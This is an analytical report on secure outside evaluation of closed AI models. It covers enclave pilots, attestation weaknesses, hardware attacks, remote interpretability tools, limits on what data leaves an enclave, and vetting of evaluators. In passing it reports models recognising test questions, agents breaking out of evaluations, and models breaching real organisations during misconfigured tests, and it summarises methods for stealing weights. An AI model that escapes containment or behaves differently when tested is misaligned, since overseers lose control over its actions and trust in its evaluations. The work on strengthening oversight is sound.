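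OpenMined first tried the procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this as a trial run that used no secret material. GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, replaced the institute's confidential tests.

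Each organisation kept its asset and a mock version on its own server. The enclave ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud, on an Nvidia H100 GPU and a processor with SEV-SNP, AMD's counterpart to TDX. Microsoft's and Nvidia's services checked the attestations. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions, and both organisations reviewed and signed it. The enclave then fetched the real assets, ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

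Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to receive the assets, run the model and send back the results. People therefore accounted for about 96% of the time, even though the test had only five rows and no secrets to negotiate over. Participants also found that the process showed them a lot of technical detail, and asked for something simpler, like the padlock a web browser shows for a secure connection.

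*Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had worked on OpenMined's earlier software, draws on interviews with AI companies, researchers, policy advisers and campaign groups between 2021 and 2023. The designer found them keen on enclaves but poorly equipped to interpret the information an enclave provides. Even when the protections worked, collaborators had trouble settling who had to approve what and how to interpret the security guarantees. One prototype was a voting screen that showed each party what a proposed computation would do with its data before the party accepted or rejected it. Screens like this could make the decisions easier to understand, but someone with authority at each organisation would still have to make them.

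The biggest gap in the pilot was that the outside researcher could see the model's full architecture. This did no harm with GPT-2, but few developers would accept it for a current model. The test was also a simple benchmark, as Bucknall and colleagues point out. OpenMined later conceded in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had missed the central milestone of two organisations trusting an enclave with their actual secrets.

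### The 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 that it had done this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter commercial models, by two outside evaluators, the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark of how safely models respond to hazardous requests. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. For the pilot, AVERI used prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute brought its own private prompts, designed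 to elicit content that would be harmful specifically in Singapore.

The test with AVERI ran on a single virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor using TDX and one 80 GB H100 GPU. The weights went into the enclave over an encrypted connection. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind did not see the prompts or responses. In earlier outside tests, Google had relied on contracts and on promises not to log the prompts.

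The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives no benchmark scores, so readers can't tell how safely Gemini answered or whether it did better on the public practice prompts than on the reserve prompts. A model that does much better on the practice prompts has quite possibly trained on them. The report's figure for the enclave's computing overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which sells the chips, and not from a measurement in the pilot. The main finding is that two pairs of organisations agreed to put real secrets into an enclave and got the test to run, which is still a considerable step from GPT-2 and five rows of public data.

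### Could Google have read the prompts?

Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The limitations that Trask and colleagues report make this claim too strong.

Running Gemini using only layers from open-source libraries required too much engineering for the project, so some proprietary operations stayed in. AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and the approved list could not cover the rest. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Yet the same report warns that untrusted code inside an enclave might copy a user's data and send it out, which the approved list was supposed to prevent. Google's model server communicated through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine, so the prompts did not need to travel over a network in normal operation. That makes an accidental leak less likely, but it doesn't show what the uninspected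 code could do.

Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected hashes, and an external party has validated the build process. But the build uses private signing keys, so nobody without them can produce an identical copy. Although AVERI could check that the machine's hashes matched Google's published values, it couldn't rebuild the system to confirm that those values belonged to the published source.

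The largest difficulty is that Google both ran the cloud and owned the model in the pilot, so AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from the operator of the machine. An enclave should keep a customer's data safe unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. But Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so a dishonest Google might have been able to vouch for a machine that wasn't running what Google claimed, without any help from Intel or Nvidia.

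There is no sign that Google did this, and its staff would have had to break the company's public promise deliberately. The pilot protects well against accidents, such as prompts sitting in a log until a training team picks them up, and these may well be the more common way for test questions to leak. It protects much less well against a developer determined to cheat, so an evaluator still depends heavily on trusting Google, as she did under the old promises not to log prompts.

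The 2024 pilot was better in this one respect, because neither Anthropic nor the UK institute owned the cloud. Trask and colleagues noted then that anyone the parties trust could run the service that checks attestations. A future test could combine real secrets with a neutral cloud and a verifier that the evaluator chooses. But the developer would then have to send its weights to another company's data centre and rely on the hardware to protect them.

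Even perfect secrecy wouldn't guarantee that the tested model is the one customers use. The developer supplies the weights, and the pilot's technical report describes no check that they matched the version on sale. Bucknall and colleagues point to Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved. An AI developer wouldn't need to detect the test, because it normally knows when one is taking place and could supply a different model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing else about it and, as a longer-term aim, proving cryptographically that the versions match. An enclave also doesn't prevent a model from recognising test questions by itself, which the power-station researcher suspects hers does.

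### Attacks on the hardware

Enclave users must trust the company that made the chip. The lowest layers of its software are closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them and compare hashes. Trask and colleagues reply that users depend on the manufacturer anyway, because its certificates back every attestation. They add that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't alter them to target one customer, and that users can refuse machines with outdated versions. This is a fair answer to the fear of a secret change aimed at one evaluator, but it is less reassuring about ordinary bugs, since a flaw in a shared layer exposes every user.

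Researchers have found many such flaws. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) list several attacks in which a malicious host interrupts an enclave at carefully chosen moments. In others, the attacker learns secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory or from the way the enclave uses the processor's cache. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), connecting a GPU to the processor also lets an attacker target the GPU itself and the transfers between the two chips. Manufacturers can often fix flaws like these with an update.

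Chipmakers can't easily fix TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed in October 2025. The attacker needs physical access to the server and puts a device between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them (SecurityWeek). The equipment cost less than $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers used it to extract cryptographic keys from both TDX and SEV-SNP, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

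Whoever has an attestation key can sign false reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a research forum, says that the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek adds that stolen keys also undermine Nvidia's protections, since an attacker can use them to run AI workloads unprotected. An evaluator could do every check correctly and still send her questions to a machine whose owner can read them.

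Trask and colleagues write that a cloud provider could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory. The TEE.fail attack had already cast doubt on this before their report came out. They do acknowledge that an enclave's guarantees fail if the chip's secrets leak.

According to the forum post, Intel and AMD both consider such physical attacks outside the scope of what their products defend against. Intel can't fix the weakness by updating the chip's internal code, and AMD plans no update. Researchers who build on these chips often exclude such attacks too. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large AI models, assumes that nobody tampers with the memory connections or swaps the GPU. An evaluator can therefore rely on an attestation to identify the running software only if nobody has tampered with the machine. Most cloud customers can rely on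 the provider's physical security to prevent tampering. In the 2026 pilot, Google provided that security.

One remedy is to put the machine where neither party has physical access to it. The evaluator would then need evidence of where the machine is, and *Proof of Cloud* tries to provide such evidence about the data centre behind an enclave. Developers have reason to resist this arrangement because they risk the greater loss. An evaluator can replace leaked questions at some expense, but a developer whose weights leak has in effect made an involuntary open release that it can't reverse. Developers will probably continue to prefer hosting the enclave themselves, the arrangement that protects the evaluator least.

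The two sides could also rely less on the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each party only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to find someone they trust with everything. They would need to trust the intermediary less if it only guarded the machine while the enclave kept the data encrypted, because it would then have to mount a physical attack to learn anything. For a few highly sensitive tests, that combination looks more convincing than an enclave in the developer's own building.

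### Larger models

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would take up about 1,000 gigabytes and need 13 GPUs of the same size just to store them. Trask and colleagues expect evaluations of frontier models to need clusters of many machines, with encrypted connections throughout, and call this the next milestone.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes existing hardware that encrypts the links between GPUs in the same system and between GPU and processor. With many separate machines, the parties would have to check the attestation of each one and protect the network that joins them. The 2024 pilot's report warned that even with encryption, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model. It also noted that someone would have to schedule large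 jobs and negotiate who pays for the computing. Developers also want software that lets evaluators write tests for the model without seeing its architecture.

Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help test highly capable models in areas like cybersecurity. They suggest that if a model tried to alter its own weights or the sandbox around it, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. This seems optimistic, because the Blackwell study describes attestation as a measurement of the software loaded at launch, so a later change would go unnoticed unless something kept measuring. Encrypted memory also stops outsiders from reading what is inside, but it doesn't confine the program. After OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody should rely on an enclave alone to contain a model of that kind.

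Trask and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is now the human work of legal agreements and code review rather than computing overhead, so more machines won't remove the delay that dominated the 2024 pilot. They would like standard attestation procedures that need almost no such work. This is plausible for a fixed benchmark, because the two parties could approve the code once and use it on every new model. OpenMined's documentation already shows how to write a policy that allows a set number of repeat runs. But when a researcher is exploring a model, each result changes what she wants to try next. If the developer has to read and approve every new piece of code, the researcher may spend most of her access period waiting.

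## How researchers study and change a model they cannot copy

In a question-and-answer test, only the model's replies have to leave the enclave. The power-station researcher also wants to read the model's activations, suppress some of them and see whether the attacks improve, all on somebody else's machines. Software for this kind of remote work already exists, although its main public service runs only models that anyone can download.

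### One job from start to finish

NNsight is a free Python library for examining and altering the internals of AI models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a computing service that runs NNsight jobs on large models. Northeastern University developed NDIF with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) explain how the two work together. In their demonstration, they give a small Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons (single numbers among the activations) to a high value. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

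To run an experiment remotely, a researcher first downloads a stand-in called the "meta version" of the model. It contains the names, order and dimensions of the layers but no weights, so it takes up almost no memory and can't answer prompts. She uses it to write her experiment inside a marked block of code in PyTorch, the programming library most AI researchers already use.

Her computer doesn't execute that block. NNsight records the operations as an "intervention graph", a plan of what to do and where in the model to do it. Write the model's own computation as a graph with variables $V$ (the values) and operations $A$ (the steps that turn some values into others), and the researcher's additions as a second graph with variables $V'$ and operations $A'$. Two sets of connections join them:

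$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \quad \text{and} \quad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The "getters" $\mathcal{G}$ carry values from the model into her code, and the "setters" $\mathcal{S}$ carry her results back into the model. A job that only reads activations has no setters, but the demonstration needs one because it overwrites three neurons. The connections can't form a loop. She can't use a value from layer 50 to change layer 20 in the same pass, because layer 50 depends on layer 20.

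PyTorch can work out the shape and type of every array without any data, so the stand-in lets her catch many programming mistakes before she submits anything. She can't use it to check whether the three neurons do what she expects.

She then sets one option, `remote=True`, and NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF spreads a very large model over many GPUs, each of which holds a slice of the weights and receives the whole graph. The GPUs run the model and carry out her operations at the points she marked. NDIF gathers the results and notifies her computer, which downloads only the values she marked with `.save()`.

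On NDIF, the researcher decides what to save. The save command keeps downloads small, which makes the service faster. In a comparison by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF edited activations much faster than Petals, an older system, because NDIF did everything on the server while Petals sent activations to the user's computer and back. The process they describe has no reviewer to check what the researcher saves. A closed model would need someone other than the researcher to decide what may leave the server.

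An intervention graph would make that person's job easier, because it is a finite list of known operations that the host can read in full before running anything. Garçon, a system Anthropic built for its own staff, instead lets researchers run any code they like on a hosted model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider that unsafe for a shared model, so every Garçon user needs a separate copy. The graph resembles the approved list that OpenMined used for hidden code, and it offers no better protection against weights disguised as results.

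### What NDIF hosts

Every model on the service is open. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, and says researchers can have other models loaded on demand, including versions saved partway through training. NDIF's *Get Started* adds DeepSeek-R1 models. Use is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded machines are for research and teaching by people with an American affiliation or collaborator. People anywhere can run the software on their own hardware.

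Remote access is useful even for models that people can download, because the largest ones are hard to run. The weights of a model with 530 billion parameters take up about a terabyte of GPU memory, so running it requires several connected machines and engineers to maintain them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on the internals of language models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%, although much better open models were available by then. A university group without a cluster is free to study a very large open model but has no practical way to run it, so NDIF provides the machines and engineers.

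NDIF planned for closed models from early on. Bau (2024), in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, calls research on open models the first achievable goal and expects the same standards to support safety audits later. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the lack of access to models like GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation, and say that companies could technically offer access while keeping their weights secret. Nothing on NDIF's pages suggests that any company has done so there, and the largest language model on its home page dates from 2024. NDIF is therefore good evidence that researchers can work on a model's internals remotely, but only weak evidence that developers will let them do so on their best models.

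### Fine-tuning a model that stays where it is

Researchers can fine-tune a model in the same way. A researcher sends the host her training examples and NNsight code, which can update weights and run training loops. The host adjusts a copy of the model's parameters, so her changes don't affect other users, and she queries the adjusted copy remotely.

Keeping a full copy of the model for each user soon becomes expensive. Training also needs much more memory than running the model, because common methods store extra numbers for every weight they change. To reduce these demands, the host usually trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leaves the original model fixed. The host can attach the researcher's adapter when she sends a query and leave it off for the next user. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention several systems that serve many adapters at once. An adapter might well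 be enough for the power-station researcher, who wants to know whether a little training brings out an ability.

Where an open model's changed weights end up hardly matters, because users could make the same changes on their own hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore say more about preventing users from interfering with one another than about what happens to a modified copy afterward. An organization hosting closed models would need rules for storing, using and deleting modified copies.

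A fully fine-tuned copy is still the developer's model, so it has to stay on the host's machines. The host should probably keep adapters too. An adapter can't run by itself, but its dimensions reveal something about the model it fits, and it would be useful to anyone who had stolen that model.

Fine-tuning may have made the changed model more dangerous than the one on sale, so access to it needs more thought. If the power-station researcher's suspicion is right, she will have produced a model that is expert at attacks and no longer refuses to help with them. Only she and named colleagues should be able to query it, and the host should log their queries. She may not need to take the attacks out of the enclave, because the host could run them there against a simulated control system and give her the success rate.

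Fine-tuned models sometimes repeat their training examples, so a developer who queries the researcher's fine-tuned copy could recover her private test problems. This risk weakens the developer's claim to query it. Bau says companies that build products on a large model similarly don't want to give their fine-tuning data to its developer, who may compete with them. He concludes that some hosts should be neutral, with no reason to compete with either side.

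Deleting the changed weights early is safest for the developer, but it makes the finding harder to check if someone later doubts it. One compromise would be to delete the weights after a fixed period for disputes and keep the original model version, training examples, code and random seed under seal, so that someone could rebuild the model. The rebuilt copy might differ slightly, because large training runs on GPUs don't always repeat exactly, so for an important finding it would be better to keep the adapter, which is small.

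### Instruments for a closed model

Once a model is running inside a hardware enclave, a researcher can't attach her usual tools to it, because enclaves are designed to stop people from looking in. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists restricted operator access among the guarantees such a service should give. Her measurement tools therefore have to be built into the software from the start, so that both sides can check them through attestation with the rest of it.

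In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) looked at how outsiders could examine a model's internals securely. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a later paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes a three-part architecture for this. A hardware enclave runs the model and the evaluator's job. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" stands between the job and the model, and gives the evaluator analytical signals without revealing the weights. A governed egress pipeline controls what leaves, to limit how much of the model anyone could extract. The paper calls the result "de facto glass-box" access, because the evaluator can measure the inside of the model without holding it.

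*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, proposes a similar design and describes the signals more clearly, listing four. The evaluator can record activations and "steer" the model by changing its internal representations as it runs. She can also see expert routing, which is how a model made of many specialised parts chooses which of them will process each word, and compute input gradients, which show how much each part of a prompt influenced the output.

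The first two items on the list would cover the power-station researcher's experiment on test-like questions. But the list leaves out fine-tuning, so she couldn't check for a hidden ability by training the model on a few solved problems. An interface like this provides much of what evaluators mean by white-box access, but it lacks fine-tuning, which is one of the most useful parts.

The ICML proposal includes three deployment arrangements that distribute trust differently, so a developer who rejects one might accept another. Any arrangement must assign the jobs of running the machines, verifying the attestation and approving what leaves, but these can be split between the developer and outside parties. For example, the developer could run the machines while a third party reviews the outputs. The developer then couldn't block a result by calling it a security risk, but the reviewer would need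 to know enough about the model to recognise a real secret.

Much of this is still a plan. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges the enclave hardware ready for production, but engineers still have to build and test the instrumentation layer. Given the physical attacks of 2025, that judgment of the hardware seems slightly optimistic for a machine in the developer's own building.

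Pour Demain has since run some of the pieces. In an enclave with eight GPUs, it used vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute that copies out a model's activations, on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. It also demonstrated its access controls. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave increased running time by 33% to 38%, compared with 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. They work for Tinfoil, whose product Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in finding the enclave good enough, but they publish the timings and explain them.

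Almost all of the extra time comes from the way the tool works. To generate text quickly, a GPU normally replays a recorded sequence of instructions. The tool can't read activations during a replay, so it makes the main processor issue each instruction separately, and an enclave has to encrypt every message between the processor and the GPU. The comparison also leaves out a larger slowdown, which the tool causes even without encryption. On the other model in the test, a run took 0.445 seconds normally and 1.567 seconds with the tool attached and the enclave off. With both on, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as the normal run. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better-designed tool could record activations from some layers and let the rest run at full speed.

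GLM-5.1 is an open model, so no developer had any secrets at stake, and the researchers report no attempt to get data past the controls. Google DeepMind's pilot of August 2026 used a closed model but returned only answers to prompts. Nobody has publicly shown an outside researcher reading and changing the activations of a closed model that its developer has put into an enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports wide academic agreement that secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but also a gap between possible and existing infrastructure.

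### How much data may leave

The most obvious way to protect the weights is to limit how much data researchers can take out. Bau proposes such a limit for closed models. He argues that if the limit is small enough compared with the size of the model, a thief would need the combined allowance of all users for months or years to copy the weights, and a watchful host would notice.

A made-up but realistic model shows how this would work. Suppose it has one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, so the whole file is 1 terabyte (TB). It has 100 layers, and for each token (a word or part of a word) every layer produces 16,384 activations at two bytes each. Recording one set of activations per layer gives

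$$16{,}384 \times 2 \times 100 = 3{,}276{,}800 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 3.3 megabytes (MB) for a single token. A million tokens, roughly the length of several novels, produce about 3.3 TB.

| What leaves the enclave | Size | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from all layers, one million tokens | 3.3 TB | 3.3 times as large |
| Activations from one layer, one million tokens | 33 GB | about 3% |
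| An adapter with 50 million weights at two bytes each | 100 MB | 0.01% |
| One linear probe | 64 KB | about one fifteen-millionth |

A fairly ordinary recording of activations is therefore larger than the model. Nobody could run the model from 3.3 TB of activations, but a host that routinely lets out files of that size could miss a theft, because the weights would fit inside one of them.

Often the researcher doesn't need the recording. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. The power-station researcher might train one to tell test-like questions from real ones. If she trains it inside the enclave, the activations can stay there, and she takes out only the probe's 16,384 learned numbers, which come to about 64 kilobytes (KB) at four bytes each. The recording would be 50 million times larger.

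Suppose the host lets its users take out a combined total of 1 gigabyte (GB) a day. Copying the weights would take 1,000 days, even if every user conspired. The same daily allowance would cover about 15,000 probes, or the complete activations for about 300 tokens, a couple of paragraphs of text. Such a limit makes stealing all the weights very slow but leaves plenty of room for research whose results take up little data.

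### Secrets that fit in two bytes

A limit on data volume does almost nothing to protect small secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed how much could leak through the ordinary interfaces that OpenAI and Google offered to customers.

For less than $20 in queries, the researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, apart from some mathematical ambiguity that no such attack can remove. This also confirmed the models' width, the number of activations each layer passes on, which is 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, they found the exact width for less than $200 and estimated that recovering the whole final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI had approved the extraction beforehand, and the researchers deleted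 the data afterwards.

The final layer is a small part of a model and cannot run a chatbot by itself. The width is more sensitive than it sounds, because it tends to go with the total number of parameters, which developers often keep secret. It is also a single number, and any whole number up to 65,535 fits in two bytes. Even a host that released only one linear probe a year would let out thousands of times more data than it takes to reveal the width.

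OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues warned them, and the changes block the attack or make it more expensive. The vulnerable interfaces had exposed log-probabilities or let users adjust how likely the model was to choose particular words. Evaluators want much the same features, and Charnock and colleagues include log-probabilities and control over sampling in their second access level. A developer that restricts these features for millions of customers can reasonably still offer them to a few vetted people, but it would have to provide them separately.

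A researcher who receives raw activations can learn the model's width without an attack, by counting the numbers in the list. NNsight's stand-in would show her the width even earlier, along with the number of layers. For a closed model, the developer could either accept that admitted researchers will learn the architecture and bind them to secrecy, or hide it behind the interface. The interface could use neutral labels for layers and return a probe's score instead of the activations behind it. Hiding more makes research harder, because a researcher can't easily plan an experiment on parts of a model that she doesn't know exist.

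Richer signals, such as gradients, may leak more about the model. Carlini and colleagues recount earlier research in which attackers who could compute gradients copied a small two-layer network almost bit for bit. They add that attacks of this kind don't scale to production language models, so the finding justifies testing gradient access before offering it, but not refusing it. They also cite an attacker who shared a server with a language model and worked out the size of all its hidden layers. A researcher whose jobs run beside the model is in a similar position, and inspecting her results would not reveal what she learned from the machine's behaviour.

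The egress review therefore has to consider what a result contains as well as how large it is. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and OpenMined tested this kind of review on training data. EleutherAI hosted a private collection of more than 200,000 documents, and an outside evaluator wanted to know whether it contained information about three fairly harmless microbes, which stood in for dangerous ones. The evaluator wrote a keyword search using mock documents with the same structure. EleutherAI could read the code and ask for changes before running it on the real collection. The search flagged about 60 documents, and EleutherAI's staff inspected them and released only a summary.

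A reviewer can read 60 documents, but can't tell by looking at the 16,384 numbers in a probe whether they describe a pattern in the activations or are a slice of the model's weights. The reviewer would have to check the code that produced them, or rerun the training and compare. Volume limits and content review each reduce the harm when the other fails. If a few stolen weights get past the reviewer inside a probe, the thief still needs about 15 million more such probes to get the rest.

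### Research that the limits obstruct

Bau expects that researchers could do the full range of legitimate work inside NDIF with minimal downloads. This is believable for the probe, because the researcher knew beforehand what she wanted to compute. But in exploratory work, a researcher who doesn't yet know what distinguishes test-like questions in the model's activations will usually save a large recording and spend weeks plotting it, sorting it and reading the examples that look strange. She can do that inside the enclave if the host gives her storage and a screen, but then everything she sees on the screen leaves the enclave. If a reviewer has to approve each plot, she will make fewer plots and mostly ask for the ones she already expects to be interesting.

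The EleutherAI trial shows how this can spoil even a simple study. A search for RSV, a common respiratory virus, found 60% of the relevant documents, but only 11% of the documents it flagged were relevant. For influenza, the figures were 57% and 21%. The organisers could calculate these figures because they already knew which documents were relevant. An evaluator working with a developer's real training data would have received a summary with no sign that most of the hits were false. EleutherAI concludes that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they submit it, because it is very hard to do so on data they can't see. It also suggests that a developer might agree to release small samples so that the evaluator could see what had gone wrong.

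Some legitimate results are also large. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into separate features, some of which people can interpret. For the model in the calculation, an autoencoder with one million features would store two lists of 16,384 numbers for each feature. At two bytes per number, it would take up about 66 GB for a single layer. Under the limit of 1 GB a day, removing it would take more than two months and use everybody's allowance for that time. The researcher could leave it in the enclave and query it there. But other groups couldn't download it, improve it or use it to check her interpretation of a feature, and these uses are much of the reason for making one.

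Findings about a closed model are also hard to replicate. A sceptic can't get the original recording of the model's activations, because it is too big to leave the enclave, and can't make a new one without being admitted too. Intervention graphs would help, since a host can store the exact experiment as a text file and rerun it years later if it has kept the same version of the model. A second team could then change one step at a time and check whether the finding still holds.

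Rerunning the same file on the same machines will expose made-up results, but it will also repeat any mistake in the host's software. If the interface mislabels a layer or rounds the activations without telling users, every team that uses it will get the same wrong answer and appear to confirm the others. Finding the mistake requires running the model on an independent system, which only the developer of a closed model can permit.

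## How evaluators are chosen

A sceptic who wants to repeat a finding about a closed model first needs access to it. Whoever grants access must judge whether she can do the work, keep secrets, run a dangerous test safely and report honestly, and there are no agreed rules for this. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) write in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that access decisions "remain ad hoc". They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with Google's support, after consulting 39 experts from AI companies, evaluation groups, governments and the security industry.

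### Technical competence

Applicants usually offer a track record as evidence of competence. Under the EU Code of Practice, outside evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing for, experience testing models, and suitable information security, and they should agree to protect commercial secrets. Nearly a year after the Code came out, regulators were still working out what should count as enough. The European AI Office's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the qualifications and independence that the Code's external evaluators should have.

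The Office chose the workshop's participants for their experience with high-quality evaluations or their influential writing on AI governance. Those criteria are sensible for a discussion but would make a poor admission rule. Evaluators mostly gain experience with frontier models by getting access to them, so selecting for experience would favour groups that developers have already picked. Selecting for influential writing wouldn't show whether an applicant can find a backdoor in a model.

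Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories take. An examiner gives the applicant a case with a known answer, if possible hidden among her routine work so that she doesn't know she is being tested. For AI, the examiner could take several copies of an open model, suppress a skill in some of them and ask the applicant which copies still have it. Che and colleagues' 65 "unlearned" models would make good test cases. A student with no institutional backing could pass a test that a well-known group fails.

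No exam for certifying evaluators exists yet. Kalkar and colleagues report that the field lacks both the criteria and the institutions for certification. They also point out that an evaluator can apply a method correctly and still draw a conclusion it doesn't support. For example, the lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues trained would have done well in an exam on familiar lies but badly on new ones. An examiner therefore has to test the evaluator and also test her method on unfamiliar cases.

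Competence is also specific to a subject. The power-station project needs somebody who understands industrial control systems and somebody who can work with activations, and few people can do both. Kalkar and colleagues propose approving evaluators for defined categories of work and letting several small groups apply together, with one of them accountable for the result. This would help specialists who could not staff a whole evaluation alone.

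When developers judge competence themselves, they may mistake familiarity for skill. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of evaluators who share social networks and ideas about AI risk with the companies' staff, and they cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture". They want teams to include people who know the settings where AI is used, such as disability advocates who test accessibility. Several in the group work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use and would gain from a broader definition of competence. But Kalkar and colleagues are right that a shared background can leave evaluators and developers with the same blind spots.

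### Information security

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to a combination of human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta's approval process couldn't prevent recipients from copying the weights once they had them.

An honest evaluator can also put the developer at risk if someone steals her login. In another of Hurel and colleagues' examples, attackers in 2025 stole login tokens from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take large amounts of customer data.

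Hurel and colleagues propose screening evaluators' staff and requiring an assessment of each evaluator's security before access begins. They also propose hardware login keys, credentials that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to report breaches and destroy data. An applicant could offer written policies, an outside security test and a record of past incidents as evidence of its security. Hurel and colleagues make the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for most of the procedures and contract terms, whereas Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body or its contractor check the evaluator's security. The oversight body seems the better choice, because a developer that wants to exclude an evaluator can nearly always find a weakness in the evaluator's security.

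How strict the check should be depends on the kind of access requested. Hurel and colleagues rate seven kinds of access against the harms each could enable, from model theft to stolen logins. They consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous, and ordinary queries and evaluation results among the least dangerous. The ratings are indicative, since they rest on published research, known incidents and the judgment of the experts consulted, and some of the threats are hypothetical. By these ratings, the power-station researcher's request to fine-tune a model would call for the strictest checks.

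An outside evaluator poses much less risk if the model stays in a research enclave, because she has no copy of the weights to lose. The host can give her a locked-down laptop and a hardware key. She still has to protect her login and keep what she learns confidential, but she doesn't need a security department. Requiring one from every applicant would exclude small groups for little benefit. Kalkar and colleagues accept this principle for quality management, where a small evaluator could use detailed written protocols instead of a compliance team.

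Staff screening can exclude foreign researchers more crudely. Hurel and colleagues list varying access by clearance or by the scope of the evaluation as one possible control. Governments generally reserve security clearances for their own citizens, so a clearance requirement could rule out a researcher before anyone considers her work. Export-control law may also limit what a developer can share. Where the law allows, it would be fairer to check whether an applicant has obligations to a foreign government or a competitor, and restrict her access accordingly. This takes longer than checking nationality, but a nationality rule could exclude a lot of good research, given how many of the open-model papers in CSET's sample had authors at Chinese organisations.

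### Containing a dangerous test

An evaluator can keep her files secure and still let the model do damage. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, ran on 15 systems.

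The contractor Irregular, which Hurel and colleagues list as a specialist in cybersecurity evaluations, ran some of the misconfigured tests. A reputation for skilled testing is therefore not enough evidence of containment. The mistakes may not have been Irregular's, because a developer and a contractor may each set up part of a test. The problem also isn't confined to outside evaluators, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were being evaluated too. A developer that requires applicants to prove containment should have to prove it for its own tests.

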